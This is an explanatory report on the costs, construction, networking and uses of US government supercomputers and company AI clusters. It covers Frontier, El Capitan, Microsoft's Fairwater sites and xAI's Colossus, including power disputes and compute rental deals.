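The price of $600 million per machine also excludes research and facility costs. *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies study of the NNSA's future computing, calls the price a very rough estimate. It puts the expected cost of the Exascale Computing Project, which paid for software and hardware research, at $1.8 billion over seven years. With the three machines, the total came to around $4 billion. Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* reports that Livermore also spent nearly $100 million on power and cooling for its computing building.

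### Installation and testing

Frontier was due at Oak Ridge in July 2021. That May, HPE showed the laboratory a list of 150 parts it could not find, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*. The missing parts were cheap ones such as bolts, gaskets and voltage regulators, and HPE assigned ten people to look for them full-time. The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its orders ahead of other customers', helped to secure most of the processors. The first of 74 cabinets arrived on 24 September and the last on 18 October.

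The machine then kept crashing, and by the TOP500's deadline in mid-May 2022 it had reached only 614 petaflop/s, barely half the speed Oak Ridge expected. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, noticed that messages from high-numbered processors took longer to handle than those from low-numbered ones. A debugging option, on by default, made the software look up each sender by searching a list from the beginning. This slowed the whole machine because every processor has to wait for the slowest one. With the option off, Frontier reached 940 petaflop/s on 26 May and 1.1 exaflop/s the next morning.

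Frontier was not yet ready for scientists when it set its Linpack record. HPCwire (2022) reported in March 2022 that the machine was due to open fully on 1 January 2023. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2023), which runs Frontier, accepted it in December 2022 and opened it to all its user programmes on 5 April 2023, almost eighteen months after the last cabinet arrived.

From 2021 onwards, Livermore installed five small versions of El Capitan so that staff could test the operating system and the weapons programs before the main hardware arrived. Once it arrived, the work went faster than at Oak Ridge. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the last compute hardware arrived in May 2024, that Livermore accepted the machine in October, and that it moved to the classified network in March 2025. The move was still about fifteen months later than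 the laboratory had expected when it signed the contract.

Acceptance depended partly on a set of benchmarks. Thirteen of these were applications, ranging from molecular dynamics and cosmology to the movement of neutrons through matter, and only one was a neural network. Livermore also tested its own programs, including Ares, which simulated a mixing fluid divided into 97.5 billion zones. Ares ran four times as fast on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, or eight times as fast per node.

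Frontier took about three and a half years from contract to acceptance and El Capitan took just over five, whereas xAI built the first part of Colossus in a few months. The comparison is a little unfair, because AMD had to develop El Capitan's chip during those years, while xAI bought chips that Nvidia was already making. But with speeds growing 2.7-fold a year, the leading company systems became about 170 times faster between El Capitan's contract and its acceptance.

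### Who uses them, and for what

The federal government owns both machines, but contractors operate them. UT-Battelle operates Frontier at Oak Ridge, and Lawrence Livermore National Security operates El Capitan at Livermore. The two machines have quite different users. Frontier is for open science, and researchers from around the world compete for time on it by submitting proposals for peer review. When Frontier opened, Oak Ridge gave access to more than 1,200 people working on more than 160 problems, including fusion reactors, possible cancer treatments and the origins of the universe.

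El Capitan serves the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which use it mainly to simulate nuclear warheads and design replacement parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also lists fusion, new materials and conventional weapons among the machine's uses. Because the work is classified, El Capitan sits on an isolated network, and the laboratory runs unclassified research on a smaller, related machine called Tuolumne. A company could also run a classified machine, but it probably could not rent the spare capacity to other customers.

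Both kinds of simulation need 64-bit accuracy and a fast interconnect, but many of the programs are limited mainly by how fast they can read data from memory. Each of Frontier's nodes can perform about 150 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Its graphics processors can read 13.08 terabytes per second from their memory, or about 1.6 trillion 64-bit (8-byte) numbers. To keep the arithmetic circuits busy, a program must perform about 90 operations on every number it fetches. AI training and Linpack consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, which easily achieves this because each number is used in many multiplications. A fluid simulation that updates each block of air from its neighbours may do only a few operations per number. On HPCG, a test that moves data more like scientific programs do, El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflop/s, or 0.6% of its theoretical peak.

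The weapons laboratories gave the National Academies committee similar evidence from their own software. In five test runs of Los Alamos codes, 64-bit arithmetic made up between 2% and 26% of the processors' operations. When Los Alamos tried a processor with faster memory, two of these codes ran about eight times as fast without modification.

Between 2010 and 2020, the computing power of a node in the ten leading supercomputers rose 137-fold, while the rate at which the node could exchange data over the network rose only sixfold.

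### Less influence over manufacturers

For decades the NNSA had specified and bought a leading system, such as El Capitan, every five or six years. The National Academies committee thought this was unlikely to work in future, and that there might be no manufacturer willing to accept the financial risk of building the next one.

Its argument was mainly economic. When the weapons laboratories began buying supercomputers built from mass-produced processors in the 1990s, several companies competed to sell them. By 2023 IBM had largely left the market, and HPE was the only American company still assembling such machines. Chip designers had far richer customers in Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also designed their own chips and did not sell them. These companies wanted hardware for cloud services and machine learning, which only partly suits the NNSA's programs. The committee recommended earlier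 and deeper collaboration on chip design, and partnerships with the cloud companies.

Reed and colleagues had made much the same case a year earlier, but Reed and Dongarra both sat on the committee, so this is hardly independent support. The NNSA also paid for the study, and its laboratories would benefit from the larger research budgets the study recommended. The facts about HPE and IBM, however, were not in dispute.

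Later events partly support the committee. A week after the study came out, Rob Neely, who directs weapon simulation at Livermore, said that the laboratory was already working more with cloud providers, including Amazon, and put the next large system at around 2030 (reprinted by StatNano, 2023). Oak Ridge went further in its request for Frontier's successor and was willing to consider machines outside the laboratory, which The Next Platform took to mean in cloud companies' data centres. Several laboratories have since partnered with chip and cloud companies.

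Manufacturers still sell to the government. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Los Alamos's next supercomputer would use its new Vera Rubin chips. Five companies, including Dell and HPE, were preparing supercomputers built from these chips, so the laboratories may soon have more assemblers to choose from, though they would also rely more on NVIDIA.

The laboratories also kept some influence over software. According to Sandia News, the laboratory's own publication, Sandia's programmers found so many faults in AMD's tools while preparing for El Capitan that they gained a lasting say in AMD's plans for those tools. That seems plausible, since fixing a fault also helps AMD's other customers. Getting AMD or Nvidia to reserve part of a chip for 64-bit arithmetic is harder, because AI companies would rather use that space for something else.

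### The loss of 64-bit speed

A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so one 64-bit multiplier takes up about as much chip area as 23 of the 16-bit kind. A company that sells mostly to AI developers therefore has a strong reason to leave out 64-bit multipliers.

Nvidia's chips show the effect. According to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the H100 of 2022 has a 64-bit speed of 67 teraflop/s with its matrix circuits and 34 without them, and the next generation, Blackwell, was slower. *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing* (Gülen, 2026) gives a figure of 33 teraflop/s for Blackwell's successor, Rubin. AMD has kept more 64-bit speed, and its MI300X, a relative of El Capitan's chip, reaches 163 teraflop/s. The H100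 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, compared with 7 times for Frontier.

Nvidia's answer is emulation, which builds a 64-bit result out of many low-precision multiplications. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each number into pieces that the AI circuits can multiply without rounding. A machine that can multiply only two-digit numbers, for example, can still find 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

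12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

This takes four small multiplications instead of one large one. With three pieces per number it would take nine, so emulation saves time only when the small multiplications are much faster than the large one.

A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, uses remainders. To multiply 12 by 34, it finds the product's remainders when divided by 7, 8 and 9, using only the remainders of 12 and 34. The product's remainders are 2, 0 and 3, and the only whole number from 0 to 503 with those remainders is 408. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the length of the numbers instead of the square of their length.

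In early 2024, researchers in Tokyo used an Nvidia chip's 8-bit integer circuits to emulate 64-bit arithmetic, and multiplied 64-bit matrices faster than the chip's 64-bit circuits could (TechBriefly, 2026). RIKEN (2025) cites a Linpack run that was 2.3 times as fast and 1.6 times as energy-efficient with emulation. Nvidia promises 200 teraflop/s of emulated 64-bit arithmetic on its Rubin chip, six times the chip's native 64-bit speed. Dan Ernst of Nvidia rejects the idea that emulation is a lesser kind of arithmetic, saying "it's still FP64" (64-bit floating point).

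Ernst is right about the accuracy, at least if the software uses enough pieces. But real simulations may gain less speed from emulation than Linpack does, because emulation speeds up matrix multiplication and Linpack does little else. Emulation also needs extra memory for the pieces. Lockwood, in *Ozaki scheme*, reports that AMD is less enthusiastic for this reason, since many scientific programs are already short of memory. Some 64-bit hardware also has to stay. In slides from June 2025, Bayraktar (2025) of Nvidia explained that programmers would have to switch emulation on, and that the software would return difficult cases to the native circuits to guarantee correct results.

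In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026), who directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, makes the more ambitious argument that 8-bit circuits could do most of the matrix work in a wide range of 64-bit programs. But the argument rests on a model and holds only under certain conditions on storage, numerical accuracy and how far the chip can overlap its tasks.

The loss of 64-bit speed probably matters less to the weapons laboratories than one would expect from the peak figures, because most of their programs cannot use the 64-bit speed they already have. For the same reason, emulation would speed up their programs less than it would Linpack. Faster memory would help them more, and AI developers want it too. But scientific buyers evidently still care about native 64-bit arithmetic, since Nvidia listed it as the first feature when presenting Vera Rubin to them in June 2026.

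## Microsoft's supercomputers for OpenAI

In July 2019, two months after the Department of Energy announced its contract for Frontier, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The two companies agreed to develop supercomputers together in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". By the time Frontier opened to all its users in April 2023, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines.

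A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget that none of the $1 billion would be Azure credits. But OpenAI now had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, so some of the money was bound to return as revenue.

### The 2020 machine

Microsoft announced the first machine in May 2020. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, and each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits per second. Microsoft built it "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI", which used it to train GPT-3. According to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements, the GPUs were Nvidia V100s.

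Microsoft said the machine would rank among the top five on the TOP500 but never submitted a Linpack score. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) worked out that a top-five rank would put it above Frontera, a 38-petaflop/s system at the University of Texas. This is plausible, since Summit first scored 122 petaflop/s with 27,648 V100s, so 10,000 of them might have scored about 44 petaflop/s. But Fugaku joined the list a month after Microsoft's claim and would have pushed a fifth-placed machine down to sixth.

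For AI work, the machine was still much slower than Summit, the government's best supercomputer. Its chips had a combined 16-bit speed of 1.25 exaflop/s, about a third of Summit's.

### Voyager-EUS2 and Eagle

Microsoft did submit some of its later systems to the Top500 list. Voyager-EUS2 came tenth in November 2021 with 30.05 petaflop/s, as Redmondmag (2021) reported, and was the first cloud system in the top ten. It ran the Linpack benchmark on 264 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, or 2,112 GPUs in all. The machine Microsoft had built for OpenAI was probably faster.

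Microsoft has disclosed very little about the system it delivered in 2022 to train GPT-4. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, compared the GPT-3 machine to a shark, the GPT-4 machine to an orca and their successor to a whale. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, guessed that the GPT-4 machine was Eagle, Microsoft's best-known entry on the TOP500. That is probably wrong, because Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, described Eagle as part of the system for the models after GPT-4.

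Eagle entered the TOP500 list in third place in November 2023, with a score of 561.2 petaflop/s. It had 14,400 H100 GPUs in 1,800 servers. According to TOP500, it solved a system of 11,796,480 equations in the benchmark run. This takes about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, so the run lasted a little over half an hour. Eagle's score has not changed since, and by November 2026 it had fallen to seventh place.

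Russinovich said in May 2024 that the 14,400 GPUs in the ranked Eagle system had been "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", and that Microsoft was now deploying the equivalent of five Eagles every month, which would be 72,000 H100s. His slides in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* put the total since November at 30 Eagles. If so, Eagle made up no more than about 3% of Microsoft's AI computing power by then. The figure seems to describe total capacity, much of it in smaller clusters, though Bisson (2024) took it to mean 30 similar supercomputers around the world.

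Frontier's Linpack score is 2.4 times Eagle's, so about 35,000 H100s on one network might have matched Frontier. Microsoft was installing twice that many each month. Microsoft could therefore probably have taken first place in 2024, though the machine could not have done paid work during the Linpack run.

Eagle consisted of ND H100 v5 servers, the same ones that any Azure customer could rent. It also ran ordinary software, including the Ubuntu operating system and Nvidia's standard mathematical libraries. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) praised this because national laboratories restrict access to approved users. But renting a few of these servers is not the same as renting Eagle. Russinovich said the only real difference between OpenAI's supercomputers and the public ones was how many servers shared one fast network; for OpenAI, the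 network connected every server in the machine.

### Turning a cloud into one machine

In training, one slow connection can leave all the other GPUs idle, so Microsoft needed a much faster network than an ordinary cloud does. Eagle used InfiniBand, a supercomputer network technology that Nvidia sells. Each GPU had a 400-gigabit connection, as much as a whole server had in 2020. The connections formed a fat tree, in which each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the switches above. With 64-port switches, two layers can connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536 but adds to the cost.

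Russinovich said that other customers' networks have 1,000 to 2,000 servers, or 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. Lockwood, who worked on supercomputers at Microsoft when Eagle appeared, thinks he meant 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs, because only large training runs justify a third layer of switches. Lockwood is probably right, because two layers of 64-port switches can connect about 2,000 GPUs.

Microsoft's newest sites, called Fairwater, use two layers of Ethernet instead. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that Ethernet lets the company buy standard equipment and avoid depending on one supplier. Each GPU has an 800-gigabit connection. Two layers can serve far more GPUs if each connection is split into, for example, eight 100-gigabit links, each to a separate network. A switch with 64 fast ports then has 512 slower ones, and two layers can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs.

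With so many links, some are always congested or broken. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that OpenAI, Microsoft and four chip companies developed to deal with this. An ordinary connection sends all its packets of data along one path, whereas MRC spreads them over hundreds. According to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), each packet carries the memory address where its data belong, so packets can arrive in any order. A congested switch can trim a packet and forward what is left, which shows the receiver that the path still works. If a packet disappears completely, MRC treats the path as failed and immediately stops using it. Converge Digest reports that the protocol is already in use at Microsoft's Fairwater.

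Distance between the machines also matters, because light takes about a microsecond to travel 200 metres through glass fibre, and longer cables cost more and fail more often. Fairwater buildings have two storeys so that racks can stand above as well as beside one another. Each rack holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, which requires liquid cooling. A row of racks draws 1,360 kilowatts, and eighteen rows would use about as much electricity as Frontier.

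A hardware failure can stop a long training run, whereas in an ordinary cloud other servers can take over. Bisson gives the example of Llama-3-70B, which took 6.4 million GPU-hours to train, equivalent to 27 days on one of Microsoft's supercomputers. That implies about 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. If each server failed once a year on average, there would be about 90 failures during the run.

Microsoft tries to find bad servers before customers get them. *SuperBench* (2024) describes tests that Azure ran on more than 24,000 A100s over 90 days while building new clusters. The tests found that 10.36% of the servers had failed or were too slow. During a training run, a system called Project Forge detects failures and restarts jobs. The training program also saves its state at intervals, so a restart loses only the work done since the last save.

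Because training can resume in this way, it needs less protection from outages than a cloud normally provides. At its Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft left out generators and backup batteries for the GPUs and relies on a grid supply that should be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year. Training also creates a new electrical problem, because the site's demand rises and falls as thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait together. Microsoft evens out the demand by running extra work during lulls, limiting the chips' power and storing energy on site.

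### The Fairwater sites

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated its computing power at 370,000 H100-equivalents. That would be roughly 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits. By that estimate, the site was the largest AI data centre in the world until Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it in December. Microsoft says the design can connect "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, so the first phase may have been smaller than the publicity suggested.

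The Wisconsin site, in Mount Pleasant, started up its equipment in April 2026 and became fully operational in June. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that it included "the world's most powerful supercomputer" (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). Epoch AI put it at 450,000 H100-equivalents, well below the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in late May. Smith could still be right if Meta's site works as several smaller machines, since Microsoft runs each Fairwater data centre as a single cluster.

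Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin site will grow to 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, more than any other site it tracks. Lehr (2026) reported in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* that the village board has approved up to 15 data centres and that construction of the second has begun. On 1 July, nearby residents filed a class action over noise, light, dust and truck traffic.

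The cost is uncertain. *Microsoft AI data center faces Wisconsin lawsuit over noise and light pollution* (Lee, 2026) gives $7.3 billion for the site, about twelve times the price of Frontier. TMTPost's *微软美国威斯康星州数据中心投运*, a Chinese news report on the opening, says that Microsoft expects to spend $4.7 billion on its Wisconsin construction between 2024 and 2028. That is only about $10,000 for each of the first data centre's 450,000 H100-equivalents, buildings included, so the $4.7 billion probably leaves out most of the chips.

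### One training run across two sites

The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft chose distant locations because no single one offered enough land and electricity, and it connected them with a dedicated fibre network called the AI WAN. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company deployed 120,000 miles of new and reused fibre for this network.

A signal takes almost 6 milliseconds to travel between the sites, several thousand times as long as it takes to cross a building. GPUs that must exchange data constantly therefore have to be at the same site. Each site usually trains its own full copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their adjustments at intervals.

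Training a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, produces 2 terabytes of adjustments to send between sites. A link carrying 10 terabits per second would need 1.6 seconds to transfer them, almost 300 times the signal's travel time. Capacity is a bigger problem than distance in this example, which helps to explain why Microsoft wanted so much fibre of its own.

Microsoft presented the two sites as an "AI superfactory" in November 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Wisconsin had no working AI capacity until April 2026, so they could not yet have trained a large model together. Russinovich said at the time that companies would need to train across several regions, but the announcement did not name a model trained that way. Some work, such as generating artificial training data, is easier to divide between sites because it requires much less communication than training one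 model on all the chips at once.

### The end of exclusivity

As OpenAI's needs grew, the two companies repeatedly loosened their agreement.

| Date | OpenAI's choice of cloud | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gets the first chance to supply new capacity | OpenAI makes a large new commitment to Azure |
| October 2025 | Microsoft loses its right to the first chance | OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI |
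| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, valid until 2032, becomes non-exclusive |

In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) convincingly attributes the October change to OpenAI's commitment to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance. In late 2023, Microsoft was reportedly planning to spend about $50 billion a year on data centres, and at that rate the commitment would have taken 28 years to fund.

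Under the latest terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and a major shareholder, and OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft pays for the buildings and chips, and OpenAI covers part of the cost later through its cloud bills. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026). This includes the revenue share, so not all of it was payment for computing. At the end of the year OpenAI still owed $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of that revenue. Microsoft bears much of the financial risk if OpenAI cannot pay, and it would also lose on its shares in the company.

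Microsoft owns and operates the hardware. OpenAI was the only user of the 2020 machine, but at Fairwater it shares capacity with Microsoft's AI researchers and with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This arrangement lets OpenAI train leading models without owning a supercomputer, but its pace is limited by how fast another company is willing to build. OpenAI now also rents from Microsoft's competitors.

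## xAI's Colossus

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had no worldwide cloud like the one Microsoft already had when it built its first supercomputer for OpenAI, and it was still renting chips from Oracle in 2024. That September, xAI's own Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, became the largest known AI data centre in the world. It remained the largest for almost ten months, until Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it.

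### A supercomputer in an old factory

xAI saved time by using an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, and says that it built the first stage in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had the computing power of 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. By 17 February 2025 it had reached 200,000.

The larger machine probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the same chip with faster memory, according to Pilz and colleagues. They estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, including central processors and network switches but not the building or its power supply. The true cost could be a third of this or three times as much. The site needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households.

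### Colossus and El Capitan at two precisions

El Capitan, the US weapons laboratories' new supercomputer, was being installed and tested while xAI was building Colossus. Comparing them therefore shows what a government and a company could each build with 2024 technology.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | El Capitan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | about 44,000 | 4.5 |
| Theoretical 16-bit speed | 198 exaflop/s | about 44 exaflop/s | 4.5 |
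| 64-bit Linpack speed | up to 7.8 exaflop/s (estimate) | 1.81 exaflop/s (measurement) | 4.3 |
| Hardware cost | about $7 billion | about $600 million | 12 |

xAI has never published a Linpack score for Colossus. The estimate in the table scales up the score of Eagle, Microsoft's machine of 14,400 H100s:

561.2 petaflop/s ÷ 14,400 ≈ 39 teraflop/s per chip

39 teraflop/s × 200,000 ≈ 7.8 exaflop/s

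Colossus would probably have scored less than this. Chips running Linpack constantly exchange data, and with 14 times as many chips as Eagle, Colossus's would have spent more time waiting for it. xAI also built its network for AI training, using Ethernet instead of Eagle's InfiniBand.

Hardware failures would have been another difficulty. Engineers usually choose a system of equations big enough to fill the machine's memory. With 14 times Eagle's memory, Colossus could have held 3.7 times as many equations, which take 52 times as many operations to solve. Even at 14 times Eagle's speed, the run would have lasted about two hours, compared with half an hour on Eagle. If each of Colossus's 25,000 servers failed once a year on average, about six would have failed during the run, and one failure normally ruins a run. A smaller system of equations would have shortened the run but lowered the score.

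Still, the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for El Capitan to be faster, which seems unlikely. Colossus was probably faster even in November 2024, when El Capitan took first place on the TOP500. Colossus had 100,000 chips then, which would put it at half the estimate, or 3.9 exaflop/s. The companies' lead therefore doesn't come only from counting low-precision arithmetic. An H100 is about as fast as one of El Capitan's chips both at 16 bits and on Linpack, so Colossus was faster mainly because it had more chips.

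Colossus's lead over El Capitan is smaller for the many scientific programs that depend on memory speed. By the manufacturers' figures, each El Capitan chip reads 5.3 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100 and 4.8 for an H200. The combined memory speed of Colossus's chips was only about three times that of El Capitan's. The Linpack estimate also does not apply to xAI's next machine, Colossus 2, because its newer Nvidia chips have a much lower ratio of 64-bit speed to AI speed.

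xAI doesn't seem to have got more for its money than the government did. At 16 bits it paid about $35 million per exaflop/s, and the government about $14 million. The cost of Colossus is too uncertain to be sure that El Capitan was the better bargain, and the government had also paid separately for some of the research behind it. But xAI was willing to spend perhaps twelve times as much on a single machine.

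### Gas turbines instead of a grid connection

xAI ran the first Colossus partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity in time. A utility can take years to build the substations and power lines for a site that uses hundreds of megawatts, while a trailer-mounted turbine can start running as soon as it has fuel and a cable to the data centre. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of the turbines. For Colossus 2, its second data centre in Memphis, xAI built a power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi.

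The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary over the Southaven plant in April 2026. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP alleges the companies installed turbines between August and December 2025 without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. By April there were at least 27 turbines, able to generate at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

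The plant has since grown. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, put the number of turbines at 69 in October. If these are as powerful on average as the first 27, they can generate about 1,265 megawatts, roughly what the computers in Colossus 2 can draw.

The growth probably also explains why estimates of the pollution differ. The NAACP's complaint gives about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an alleged 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The lower figure is 63 tons for each of 27 turbines and the higher is 72 tons for each of 69, so the estimates per turbine are fairly consistent.

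xAI's defence is that it followed the advice of Mississippi's environmental regulator. In July 2025 the regulator told the company that it needed no permits, because the turbines were "mobile", since they stood on trailers, and "temporary", since each would stay for less than twelve months. The regulator has since let some of them run for another five months, because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, are late. It maintains that the plant complies with state rules. xAI also argued that the Constitution does not allow citizens' groups to bring such suits at all. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) puts the plaintiffs' view: citizen suits are an "essential backstop" when regulators fail to hold polluters to account.

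The federal government took xAI's side, although it did not own Colossus 2. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Lin reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has helped to launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. The department also argued that it could end the suit because a federal agency enforces the Clean Air Act. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that by 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it had the power to end the suit.

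Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court, and that citizens' groups could sue. By early November the court had not decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls. The ruling removes much of the company's case for operating without permits, though the regulator's assurance might still help xAI argue for lower penalties.

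### Renting to a rival

Early in 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI in an all-stock deal. According to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, the combined company spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three months of the year, more than three-quarters of its capital expenditure. In May it agreed to rent all of the first Colossus, now called Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a competitor whose AI Musk had called "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year.

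The companies then enlarged the deal twice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, traced the changes through the companies' announcements and securities filings.

| Date of document | What Anthropic rents | Price | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | All of Colossus 1: over 220,000 GPUs, over 300 MW | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 12 June 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
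| 26 October 2026 | More capacity, with full delivery due in December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery; up to $120.5 billion in all, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

Musk, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, explained the rental by saying that his company had already moved training to Colossus 2. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a less flattering but compatible account from Bloomberg that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

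Colossus 1 had a mixture of chips. TechInformed's *anthropic turns to spacex for claude capacity* lists H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. If xAI had added about 32,000 GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, to the original 200,000 chips, the total would be 232,000 GPUs and 280,000 H100-equivalents, which fits both Anthropic's count and Epoch AI's estimate. Such a mixture is awkward for a single training run, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones, but it matters much less for inference. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the capacity would directly benefit the company's paying subscribers, which suggests that Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 largely for inference. Colossus 1 could therefore still be very useful to Anthropic even though it was no longer ideal for xAI's training.

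The price also gave SpaceX a strong reason to rent out Colossus. Under the original terms, Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The monthly rent of $1.25 billion, enough to buy two El Capitans, works out to about $3,850 for each of the 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 an hour. At that rate, rent would cover the original $35,000 cost of a chip and its share of the other hardware in about nine months. The real period is longer because newer chips cost more and SpaceX also has to pay for electricity and staff. Even so, Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

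Anthropic was short of computing power and had little time to build its own. Colossus 1 was already running, and Anthropic expected to have all of its capacity within a month. By October it had agreed to pay far more. At the full rate, it will pay SpaceX alone $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with a total computing bill of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

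It is less clear what the extra money buys. At June's price per GPU, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 and 2 together had perhaps 820,000 in late November, if each chip in Colossus 2 is worth about 2.5 H100s. SpaceX uses some of them itself. Either the price per GPU has risen, or the agreements include chips that SpaceX had not yet installed.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had no working capacity in early September 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October and 560,000 in April 2026. By late November 2026 it had reached 1,475,000, more than seven times the computing power of the original Colossus in early 2025.

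SpaceX is still developing AI. In its May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Epoch AI also lists Cursor, a maker of programming software that has signed a merger agreement with SpaceX, among the site's users. But other customers have joined Anthropic. Google, which owns more AI computing power than any other company, pays SpaceX $920 million a month and from 2027 can give 90 days' notice to end the deal (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) gives a price of $150 million a month until 2029 for Reflection AI, a smaller developer.

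SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). The company's filings support this. "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. Three months of Google's rent at the full rate would equal another 19% of that revenue. Musk has warned his engineers that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI.

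xAI thus showed that a company could build a record machine without first being a hyperscaler, but within two years it was earning more from such machines as a landlord than it could be sure of earning as a developer. SpaceX owns and operates Colossus 1, while Anthropic uses it and pays rent that probably more than covers its cost. Neither party is tied to the arrangement for long. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period, and the company told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models. From early 2027 Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its computing power at three months' notice, and SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue.

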